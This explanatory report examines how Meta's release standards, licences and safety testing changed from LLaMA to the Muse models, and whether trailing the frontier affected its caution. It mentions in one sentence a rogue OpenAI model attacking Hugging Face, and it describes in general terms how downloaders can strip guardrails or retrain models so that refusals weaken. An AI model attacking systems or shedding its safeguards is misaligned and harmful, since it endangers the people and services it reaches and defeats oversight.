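# Meta's release standards from LLaMA to Muse, and whether falling behind changed its caution

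## What a release standard is, and the models Meta has released

Meta launched its Llama family of large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, in February 2023. From Llama 2 onward, most people and companies could download the models after accepting Meta's licence. Meta launched a later family, Muse, as a closed product in April 2026, and has since released two Muse models for download while keeping the rest private. For most of this period, Meta's models trailed the frontier, the most capable models of the day, which usually came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Trailing may have loosened Meta's caution, tightened it, or mattered less than the law, Meta's business interests and the growing power of the models.

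### Weights, and why a developer cannot take them back

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. They fit into ordinary files. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta published in August 2026, has 30 billion weights. A model of that size normally needs more than 55 gigabytes of memory, but according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta reduced this to under 20 by storing each weight in about four bits. Private owners can now run large models too. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers.

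In an open-weight release, the developer publishes these files for download under whatever licence it chooses. Meta usually calls this "open source". In a closed deployment, the weights stay on the developer's machines. Users send questions through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software connect, and receive only the answers.

Closed and open-weight releases differ most when people find a dangerous flaw. The developer of a closed model can change it overnight for everyone, block an account, limit how fast anyone may use it, or switch it off. It can do none of this to copies of an open-weight model that others already have. On Muse Spark Open's first day, seven companies were hosting it and four sites offered the files for download. Meta could ask those companies to remove the model, publish a safer version, or sue somebody who broke the licence, but a copy on a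 private disk would still work. Releasing the weights is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

Releasing a model's weights also leaves out some of its safeguards. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) attributes the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, later safety training, and system-level guardrails. Data filtering and safety training shape the weights, so their effects remain in any downloaded copy. System guardrails are mostly separate programs that screen questions and answers, and they work only if someone runs them. Meta gives some of these programs away, including Llama Guard. In a submission to a US government agency, Meta (2024) wrote that they increase safety "when combined with our models", but downloaders can run the models without them. Downloaders can also train a model further,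 which may weaken its refusals.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 version of its written safety policy, sets stricter tests for open-weight models than for closed ones. Testers of a closed model assume an attacker who can use the API and knows the best current methods for getting forbidden answers. Testers of an open-weight model must assume the attacker can also retrain it. Before publishing weights, Meta's staff are supposed to train the model on the dangerous subject themselves, to estimate the most it could do for an attacker. A model that passes the tests for closed release could therefore still fail those for open release.

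Open release is not inherently careless. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model, and Meta argued in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) that openness also keeps power from gathering in a few hands. Defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else controls. In July 2026, a rogue OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open-weight model for its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

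### The parts of a release standard

A developer's release standard is the set of conditions, written or unwritten, that it applies before letting others use a model, along with what it tells them about the model. Meta's standard has five parts.

Access rules and licences determine who may use a model and for what. Meta has approved researchers for access one by one, written its own licences for other models, and released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use.

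Before releasing a model, developers use safety testing to find out how it could do harm. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model behave harmfully. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with a stated alternative, such as a search engine. Results depend heavily on which version of the model is tested. Under its current framework, Meta typically tests a model before adding safeguards, then judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

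Written thresholds commit the developer in advance. In its 2024 submission, Meta described responsible release under headings such as "robustness and safety" and "accountability and governance", and added that "we are not dogmatic in our approach" to open source. These headings are goals and don't specify when Meta would hold a model back. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, first published in 2025, did specify this, and the 2026 version does so differently. If releasing a model could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophes on Meta's list (a small group of unskilled people acquiring a biological weapon, for instance), Meta now rates the model "high" risk and promises not to deploy it until safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

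Customers, regulators and other developers act on a company's public performance claims, often before anyone outside the company has tried the model. Even an honest claim involves choices. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember as matching the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a widely used index, at about a third of the cost. The scores match only when rounded to 36, from 35.8 and 36.2. The same page includes a coding test that Muse Ember lost, 27.2 to 34.9, so readers can allow for the favorable presentation. Readers of the Llama 4 scores in 2025 were worse off, because some of those scores came from special versions that Meta had not released.

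The last part of a release standard is the choice to publish the weights or withhold them. Meta's 2026 framework ranges from internal use, through trials on a small percentage of users, to closed release and finally open release. Shortly before the first Muse model came out, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to open versions of its new models eventually, but first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure the models added no new level of safety risk. The first reason is commercial and the second is about safety, but outsiders can't tell from a closed release which one led Meta to withhold the weights.

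The parts of a release standard need separate treatment because they can move in opposite directions. In early 2025 Meta published its first written thresholds, which tightened one part of the standard. About two months later it launched Llama 4 with those unrepresentative scores. A single judgment about whether Meta had become "more careful" that spring would average the two and mean very little.

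### The models

The table lists Meta's main language models from the first LLaMA up to November 2026. It leaves out side projects such as the screening programs and the image generator Muse Image. Sizes are parameter counts in billions (B). Some newer models have two figures, total and active, because they consist of many blocks of weights ("experts") and use only a few of them for each piece of text. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes, explains that in the expert layers of the Llama 4 model Maverick, each piece of text passes through one shared expert and one of 128 others, but all of them must be held in memory. The total therefore determines how much hardware an owner needs, and the active count determines roughly how much arithmetic each word requires.

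| Model | Date | Sizes | Access at release | Unit at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 Feb 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | Approved researchers | Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) |
| Llama 2 | 18 Jul 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Open weights | Generative AI group |
| Llama 3 | 18 Apr 2024 | 8B, 70B | Open weights | Generative AI group |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 Jul 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Open weights | Generative AI group |
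| Llama 3.2 | 25 Sep 2024 | 1B, 3B, 11B, 90B | Open weights | Generative AI group |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 Dec 2024 | 70B | Open weights | Generative AI group |
| Llama 4 | 5 Apr 2025 | Scout 109B, Maverick 400B (17B active in each) | Open weights | Generative AI group |
| Muse Spark | 8 Apr 2026 | Undisclosed | Closed: Meta's apps, API preview for selected users | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 Jul 2026 | Undisclosed | Closed: API | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
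| Muse Spark 1.2 | By 10 Aug 2026 | Undisclosed at launch | Closed at first | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 Aug 2026 | 30B | Open weights | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | By 12 Oct 2026 | Undisclosed | Closed: paid use | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Muse Wonder, Muse Wonder Full | 12 Oct 2026 | Undisclosed | Closed: API (Wonder only) and Meta's coding product | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
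| Muse Spark Open | 15 Oct 2026 | 816B (42B active) | Open weights | Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Muse Ember | 9 Nov 2026 | Undisclosed | Closed: API | Meta Superintelligence Labs |

Fortune (2026) correctly dates the open-weight Llama family to February 2023, but Meta gave the first model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. Meta also previewed a third, much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, but did not release it. The Muse Spark updates are harder to date. Meta announced version 1.1 in a dedicated post, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, while version 1.3 appears as a point of comparison in Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) and, with a cost of $2.39 per benchmark task, in Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2. Meta's announcement gives no version number, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had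 promised the weights of 1.2 in August, and the file name of the announcement's preview image contains "1-2".

The longest gap between releases in the table is the year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, when Meta rebuilt its AI work under new people. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that critics panned Llama 4 as a dud. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and made that company's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, leading the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. After the gap, Meta made eight releases in seven months and published the weights of two. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as any model Meta had opened before. Three days earlier, Meta had released Muse Wonder Full, which belongs to the series it calls its most capable, without publishing the weights.

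### What trailing might do to caution

One might expect a developer that has fallen behind to cut corners. Testing takes weeks and ties up scarce staff, and the delay is harder on a company whose current product is weak. Such a company needs attention from developers, investors and the researchers it hopes to hire, and it can win some by giving weights away or selecting flattering benchmark scores. It can also excuse a less careful release by pointing out that somebody else has already released a stronger model.

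The other expectation starts from the same fact. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what is already available, so a weaker model adds little if a would-be attacker can already use a better one. A trailing developer may therefore have less to fear from its own models. It may also have less to lose by waiting, because it has no lead to protect. The point about waiting is open to dispute, since a model that is already behind becomes outdated quickly, and there may be no demand for it after a three-month delay.

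Much of the argument from marginal risk depends on which models are compared. OpenAI can screen the use of a closed model, check accounts and shut off access, so the existence of that model does not make a slightly weaker downloadable one harmless. It is fairer to compare an open-weight release with other models that people can already download, because a developer can trail the frontier and still release something that nobody could download before. Meta's position has been different in that comparison. It calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from any US company, although the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in August put Chinese start-ups in the lead worldwide.

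Publishing weights is weak evidence of carelessness, because a model that adds no danger needs little caution. Withholding them is about equally weak evidence of care, since a company may simply want to sell access. Better evidence that falling behind loosened Meta's standard would be tests that Meta ran on one model and dropped for a stronger successor, reported scores from a version nobody could use, or a threshold relaxed just as a model came near it. Evidence of tightening would be a delay that Meta explained by a specific danger when a release would have helped its business, or testing that held steady or grew while the company was furthest behind. If changes in the standard follow new laws or new plans for selling access, and frontier developers make the same changes at the same time, falling behind probably had little to do with it.

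Comparing Llama 4 with Muse Spark is a poor way to test whether falling behind changed Meta's caution. Between the two, Meta replaced the team and its leadership, rewrote its safety framework and built a much stronger model, and any of these could explain a change in conduct. Comparisons within the Llama years hold more of these factors constant, because the same group released models both when Meta was close to the frontier and when it had fallen well behind.

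## How far behind the leading models Meta was at each release

How far Meta was behind the leading models depends on whether the gap is measured in benchmark points or months. Llama 3 was only about 5 points behind the best rival but more than a year behind in time. Llama 4, released a year later, was well behind on both measures. Neither measure shows a steady decline in Meta's position.

### Score gap and lag

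The score gap is the best rival's score minus Meta's, on the same index, on the day Meta released its model. The lag is the time that had passed since a rival first reached Meta's score. Write D for Meta's release date, M for its model's score, F for the best score any rival had on that date, and T for the earliest date on which a rival had scored M or higher. Then:

- score gap = F − M
- lag = D − T

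yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defined lag in the same way to compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, and gave an example that shows why the score gap matters too. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. That is a short lag, but the best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was 9 points higher.

Both measures need a single index that covers every model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by combining many benchmarks, because a single benchmark stops separating models once the best ones get nearly everything right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, so twenty points correspond to about fourteen months of progress at the frontier in that period. Unless stated otherwise, the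 ECI scores below come from one table Epoch AI published in May 2026.

Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scores 133.13. When Meta released it on 5 April 2025, the best rival available was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out eleven days earlier and scores 145.07, so Maverick was 11.94 points behind. The first rival to score at least 133.13 was OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out on 12 September 2024 and scores 135.97. Maverick therefore lagged by 205 days, or 6.7 months.

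The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Epoch publishes a range around each score, and Maverick's runs from 129.73 to 138.87. Scores also change when Epoch adds benchmarks. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page gave the largest Llama 3.1 model 128, and its *Llama 4 Maverick (FP8)* page gave Maverick 134. The May 2026 table lists them at 129.05 and 133.13. A one-point gap is therefore effectively a tie, but a twelve-point gap is real.

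### From LLaMA to Muse Spark

The table applies both measures to Meta's strongest scored model at each main release.

| Meta's model | Release | Meta's ECI | Best rival on that date | Score gap | First rival to reach Meta's score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 24 Feb 2023 | 109.32 | None scored | Unknown | None scored | Unknown |
| Llama 2 70B | 18 Jul 2023 | 113.14 | GPT-4, 125.96 | 12.82 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | At least 4.1 |
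| Llama 3 70B | 18 Apr 2024 | 122.65 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.78 | 5.13 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 129.05 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 | 0.95 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jun 2024 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 Apr 2025 | 133.13 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 145.07 | 11.94 | o1-preview, Sep 2024 | 6.7 |
| Muse Spark | 8 Apr 2026 | 155.11 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.73 | 2.62 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, Feb 2026 | 2.0 |

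Epoch has a score for the first LLaMA but none for the rivals that existed when it came out, including the GPT-3.5 model OpenAI released in November 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI launched eighteen days after LLaMA, scores more than 16 points higher. The missing GPT-3.5 score also makes Llama 2's lag uncertain. Two later versions of GPT-3.5 score 117.87 and 114.16, both above Llama 2, so the 2022 version may also have scored at least as high as Llama 2. In that case, Llama 2's lag was closer to eight months than four.

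Meta caught up by July 2024, partly because the leading models had been improving slowly. The best score rose by only 4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, while Meta gained almost 16 points in the year between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. This is why Llama 3 looks so different on the two measures. GPT-4 was already slightly ahead of it thirteen months earlier, and rivals had improved little since.

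Llama 3.1's lag of one month becomes a little over two months if GPT-4o counts as a match. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scores 128.91, which is 0.14 below Llama 3.1. Meta took sixteen months to pass GPT-4 itself. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a separate benchmark called WeirdML, likewise finds that more than a year passed before Llama 3.1 405B replicated GPT-4's capability. The short and long lags are both correct, because Meta was slow to reach the level of early 2023 but few rivals had gone far beyond it by then.

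The gap reopened over the following nine months. The frontier rose by 15 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Meta's best score rose by 4. Much of the frontier's gain came from reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first of these, and Meta released no reasoning version of Llama 4. Maverick was 4.6 points behind GPT-4.5, a strong rival without that training, so reasoning accounts for more than half of the 12-point gap. Llama 4 looked closer for a while because Meta promoted a disputed score on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chat models by people's votes.

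Meta's staff could not have known the exact gap when they planned Llama 4's release, because Epoch calculated its scores later and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out less than two weeks before Llama 4. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best available rival would have been OpenAI's o1, which scored 142.83, and the gap would still have been large, at 9.7 points. OpenAI had released o1 in December 2024, so Meta had months to notice that it was behind.

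A year later, Muse Spark reduced the gap to 2.6 points and the lag to two months. Its score range overlaps with those of GPT-5.4 Pro and every other model ahead of it. Meta was thus closer to the frontier when it began withholding its flagship's weights than at any main release since Llama 3.1. An explanation of the closed release based on Meta's weakness would have to account for why it came after the recovery.

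Measured by the score gap, Meta was well behind the leading models in July 2023, had nearly caught up by July 2024, was well behind again in April 2025 and recovered in April 2026. Llama 2's gap was slightly larger than Llama 4's, and the same group at Meta made both models, as well as Llama 3.1. If trailing by itself made Meta careless, some sign of carelessness should therefore appear in 2023 as well as in 2025.

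### The later Muse models, on a second index

Epoch's May 2026 table includes nothing after the first Muse Spark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, scores most of the later ones on its Intelligence Index, where Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 both round to 36. The index uses a different scale from ECI, so scores on one can't be subtracted from scores on the other. It is also a poor check on the Llama years because its designers chose hard, recent benchmarks. Models from 2023 therefore score low and their order is noisy, as yaroslavvb notes.

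Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) scores the first Muse Spark at 52, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same three companies are ahead of it on Epoch's index. Meta gave Artificial Analysis early access to the model, but Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself.

By August, Artificial Analysis had revised its index, and its *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) lists the April model at 43 instead of 52. The revised index was also less favorable to Meta. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Muse Spark 1.1 effectively tied at 51 with GPT-5.4, a model from early March. Meta thus took about four months to match GPT-5.4 on this measure, and the first Muse Spark was 8 points short of it. Version 1.1 still trailed the frontier on professional, multi-step work, so Epoch's scale may overrate the first Muse Spark somewhat if it gives less weight to such work.

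Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) rescored the earlier versions, so Meta's progress through the summer can be followed on one edition. It also dates version 1.3 to 2 September. The table below uses only scores from that page and compares each Muse model with the best rival on sale when Meta released it.

| Meta's model | Date | Artificial Analysis score | Best rival then | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
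| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 Jul 2026 | 53 | Claude Fable 5, 62 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 Aug 2026 | 57 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, general release | 2 Sep 2026 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, partner preview | 2 Sep 2026 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 4 |

Meta kept closing the gap, but more slowly than Artificial Analysis' headline, "Meta reaches the frontier", suggests. The headline is accurate in one sense, since only Anthropic's models scored higher than the preview. But Meta was at least two and a half months behind, because Claude Fable 5, which scores 62 on this edition, was available by mid-June.

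Reported scores suggest at most a tie between Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. On version 4.1.1 of the index, Muse Spark 1.3 reportedly scored 62 and Astra 61, but the 62 belongs to a preview that only Meta's partners could use. The version on general release scored 61. Artificial Analysis's September post also doesn't name an index version or include Astra, so it does not show that the two scores are on the same scale.

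Later scores are even harder to compare. In September, Artificial Analysis put the cost of running Muse Spark 1.3 at $0.55 per index task. In November, Mint reported a figure of $2.39. The November figure may be for the more expensive preview version, but such a large increase probably means that the tasks changed too. Muse Ember's score of 36 in November therefore doesn't show that it is barely half as capable as Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Wonder, the October model that Meta calls part of its most capable series, came too late for either comparison, and its distance from the leading models is unknown.

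### The gap among open-weight models

Against the models that people could already download, the fairer comparison for marginal risk, Meta's position changed more sharply.

Llama 2 was the best open-weight model when it was released, scoring almost 10 points above Falcon-40B, the strongest earlier model from another developer that has a score. Less than four months later, in November 2023, the Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B, which scores 117.40, about 4 points more than Llama 2. Llama 3 put Meta narrowly ahead again in April 2024, but DeepSeek-V2 passed it in May, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B did in June. Llama 3.1 405B then put Meta ahead again, by more than 3 points.

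Meta did not regain the lead with Llama 4, the generation after Llama 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had matched Llama 3.1 in September 2024 with fewer than a fifth as many parameters. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.13 in December, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 139.86 in January 2025. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April, a hundred days after DeepSeek-V3, also scored 133.13, which was 6.7 points below R1. Later that month Alibaba released Qwen3-235B, which scored 139.73, and in July another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K2, which scored 140.60.

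These gaps matter for judging Meta's decisions to publish weights. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed models and was the strongest model anyone could download, so its release could have given attackers something new. Llama 4 was weaker than a model that had been available to download for over two months, so Meta had less reason to worry about its marginal risk, and lighter testing would be easier to defend than for Llama 3.1. Had Meta published the first Muse Spark's weights in April 2026, it would have retaken the open-weight lead by a clear margin. Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model with a score in Epoch's table, came out twelve days after Muse Spark and scores 151.60, which is 3.5 points lower.

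The best open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026, with an average score gap of 8 points. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than it. This test is lenient, because the open-weight model passes if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the simulated rescorings that Epoch uses to measure uncertainty. If its score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The lags in Meta's table use that stricter kind of comparison, so they should be compared with the six-month figure. In October 2025, Epoch estimated a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

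Epoch warns that its 2026 estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Leading closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and Epoch can't score those.

Meta rejoined the open-weight competition in October 2026 with Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this model is Muse Spark 1.2. On the September edition of the Artificial Analysis index, version 1.2 scored 57, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 60, and the best closed model scored 66. These scores are consistent with Meta claiming only to have the most capable US open-weight model. However, on the day of Meta's release, Artificial Analysis listed Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the leading US open-weight model, with a score of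 26. It may have written that before Meta's weights appeared, and the 26 is probably on a newer scale than the 57.

Models with similar general scores can also differ in the skills that matter most for safety. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, updated the day after Muse Spark Open came out, puts open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones on an index of cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 the strongest of them. Epoch had probably not tested Meta's model by then. Open-weight models trail further in hacking than in general ability, so a new one that only matches GLM-5.3 overall could still be a good deal better at hacking. Only tests of hacking, such as Meta's own, can show whether it is.

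## Who could download the models, and on what licence

Meta made its biggest change to access between February and July 2023, when it stopped vetting researchers one by one and let almost anyone download its models and build products on them. Its licences changed much less over the next two years, even as it moved closer to the frontier and then fell further behind.

### LLaMA and the leak

Meta would accept applications for the first LLaMA from academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories, and decide them case by case, according to its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). It said it chose a non-commercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

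Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* let users copy, alter and share the software only for their own non-commercial research. It barred military, nuclear, surveillance and biometric uses, as well as bypassing any protection Meta had built in. Meta could cancel the licence at any time by giving notice, even if the user had done nothing wrong.

The arrangement depended on every approved researcher keeping the files private, and it lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. Copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download pieces from one another, so no single company can take a file down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public.

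Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a copy on copyright grounds, and that copy went offline, but Meta could not remove the torrents. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta had no plans to stop sharing its research openly.

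Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that Meta was "in the worst place of all" because the general public still could not get the model easily, but any malicious person who looked for it could. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a "race to the bottom" in which companies moved from tight control of their models to wide distribution. He thought Meta was using open access to distinguish itself. Anthropic competes with Meta, so Clark had an interest in the argument, but his account matches the worry that a trailing company will give weights away to win attention.

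### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They accused Meta of releasing LLaMA without any meaningful assessment of the risks. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread far beyond the approved researchers, because it had done so little to prevent this. Their main objection was that criminals could now keep the model permanently.

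The senators gave an example in which ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and needing money, while LLaMA wrote it. Meta had released LLaMA as a general-purpose base for other people's research, without the training that makes a chatbot refuse such requests. The comparison was therefore unfair to LLaMA as a product, but it accurately described what people could now download.

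The senators' evidence of actual harm was thin. They cited people using LLaMA to automate Tinder conversations, and a Stanford chatbot called Alpaca, built on LLaMA, which its makers took down after it gave false answers. The headline of the article they cited for Alpaca also mentions rising costs. They had a stronger case about Meta's preparation, because Meta had published few details of its testing apart from measurements of bias, and much less than OpenAI had published about GPT-4. The senators also acknowledged that open models let more people find and fix flaws, and that leaving AI to a few large companies has its own dangers.

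They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. They also asked whether Meta had a policy for deciding when a model was too capable to make public. Meta did not publish one until 2025.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, but he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open research at a staff meeting that week, according to VentureBeat. The senators had asked for answers by 15 June, and Meta appears never to have published a written reply. About a week after the letter, VentureBeat described reports that Meta was preparing a commercial release. The senators may have affected Meta's testing, but they did not persuade it to restrict access, and Llama 2 came out on 18 July, six weeks after the letter.

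Others defended the release by arguing that it added little risk. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and not much bigger than models that open-source groups had already published. He added that Falcon, a new open model from the United Arab Emirates, was better than LLaMA, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. This argument was more convincing in June than it would have been in March, because Falcon came out after the leak and GPT-NeoX, the earlier open model in Manning's comparison, had 20 billion weights against 65 billion for the largest LLaMA. The leak did give the public something new, though perhaps only for a few months.

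### The Llama 2 community licence

With Llama 2, Meta stopped asking who people were and why they wanted the model. Anyone who gave Meta their contact details and accepted the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* could use the model free of charge, including in commercial products. Licensees could pass the weights on as long as they included the agreement, so people could get a copy without giving Meta their details. Meta also gave up its right to cancel a licence at will, and could now do so only if the licensee broke the terms or brought certain intellectual property claims over Llama.

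If a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before Llama 2's release, it had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Because the count was fixed at that month, a start-up that grew past 700 million later would keep its rights to Llama 2. Fortune (2023) read the clause as an attempt to lock out rivals. It has no obvious safety purpose, since the largest companies have the most staff to test a model and the most to lose from a scandal.

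Licensees also could not use Llama 2 or its output to improve another large language model, unless that model was built on Llama 2. Developers can train a weaker model cheaply on a stronger model's answers, and Meta did not want competitors to do this with its work. The rule may have slowed the spread of capability a little. But the licence allowed retraining of Llama 2 itself, so anyone who wanted a dangerous model could start there.

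The licence included an acceptable use policy, which forbade using the model for terrorism, human trafficking, fraud, disinformation, malware, illegal weapons, military purposes, operating critical infrastructure, or practising medicine or law without a licence. These terms were much more detailed on crime and deception than the LLaMA licence. They no longer named surveillance or biometric processing, although they did forbid espionage and handling sensitive personal information without legally required consent. They also no longer forbade users to bypass the model's built-in protections.

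### What changed between Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, from April 2024, repeats Llama 2's list of prohibited uses almost word for word. Meta also kept the ban on using Llama's answers to train other models.

In July 2024, with Llama 3.1, Meta lifted its ban on using Llama's answers to train other models. Developers who distributed a model trained this way had to give it a name beginning with "Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer who uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a training dataset and must then begin the new model's name with "Llama". Llama 3.1 405B was almost level with the best closed models, so its answers were worth copying, and the naming rule gave Meta publicity whenever a developer released a model trained on them. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* kept the 700-million-user limit.

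Llama 3.2, released two months later, included the first Llama models that could take images as well as text. Meta did not license these multimodal models to people living in the European Union or companies based there. This exclusion is in the *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 but not in the one for Llama 3.1. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reported that Meta had blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" but still planned to release the models in the UK, which has similar data protection law. Meta therefore probably withheld the models because of how EU regulators might apply the rules, not because it thought the models were dangerous.

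The details of the exclusion support this reading. An American company can build a product on a multimodal Llama model and sell it in Europe, and it can have developers in its Paris office do the work, according to Meta. A French company can't build the same product. The rule limits which companies and individuals have a licence from Meta, but it doesn't protect Europeans from the model, because they can still use products built on it.

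Meta also put the exclusion in its policy for Llama 3.3, although the only Llama 3.3 model handles just text. This confused at least one user, ptrdvn, who posted *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, and Meta's account replied that the model was text-only. The exclusion covered all of Llama 4, because both released models accept images.

Some changes concerned safety. Meta barred Llama 3.2 users from connecting the model to other software designed to produce unlawful content. By April 2025, its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also forbade activities covered by two American laws on biological and chemical weapons. After the first LLaMA, Meta had dropped its ban on removing safety measures, and the Llama 4 policy restored it. Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests now broke the licence in itself, whereas under Llama 2 a user broke the terms only by doing something forbidden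 with the retrained model.

Apart from names, dates and web addresses, the rest of the licence is essentially the same in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

Meta calls these models open source, but the OSAI Index (2025), a European guide to how open AI models are, notes that the Open Source Initiative does not recognise the Llama 4 licence. The initiative maintains the usual definition of open source, under which a licence can't exclude particular users or purposes, so a licence with a list of forbidden uses doesn't qualify. In 2026 Meta instead chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such list, for Muse Glimmer.

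### Military use

The use policies for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 all forbid military use, which Meta lists among activities that risk death or injury. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an earlier Llama model with 13 billion weights into a tool for military intelligence work. Meta called this unauthorised and contrary to its policy. Its spokesperson also said a single outdated American model was unimportant when China was investing so much in AI.

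Three days later, Meta announced that US government agencies working on defence and national security, and their private contractors, could use Llama. Meta had probably planned this before the report came out, because it named more than a dozen partner companies and could hardly have recruited them all over a weekend.

Meta kept its ban on military use when it made the exception. The Llama 4 policy, published five months later, still includes the ban, but Meta invites government agencies and their partners to ask for permission, which it considers case by case. An American defence contractor can get a licence that a Chinese military institute cannot. Both can still get the weights, so the ban made the Chinese project a breach of contract but did not prevent it.

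The spokesperson's argument about China again relied on marginal risk. It was reasonable for a small model from 2023, but it is less convincing for the much stronger Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone in China could also download by then.

### What Meta can enforce

If a licensee breaks the use policy, Meta can terminate the licence, and the licensee must then delete the model. But Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model answers, and it asks the public to report violations by email.

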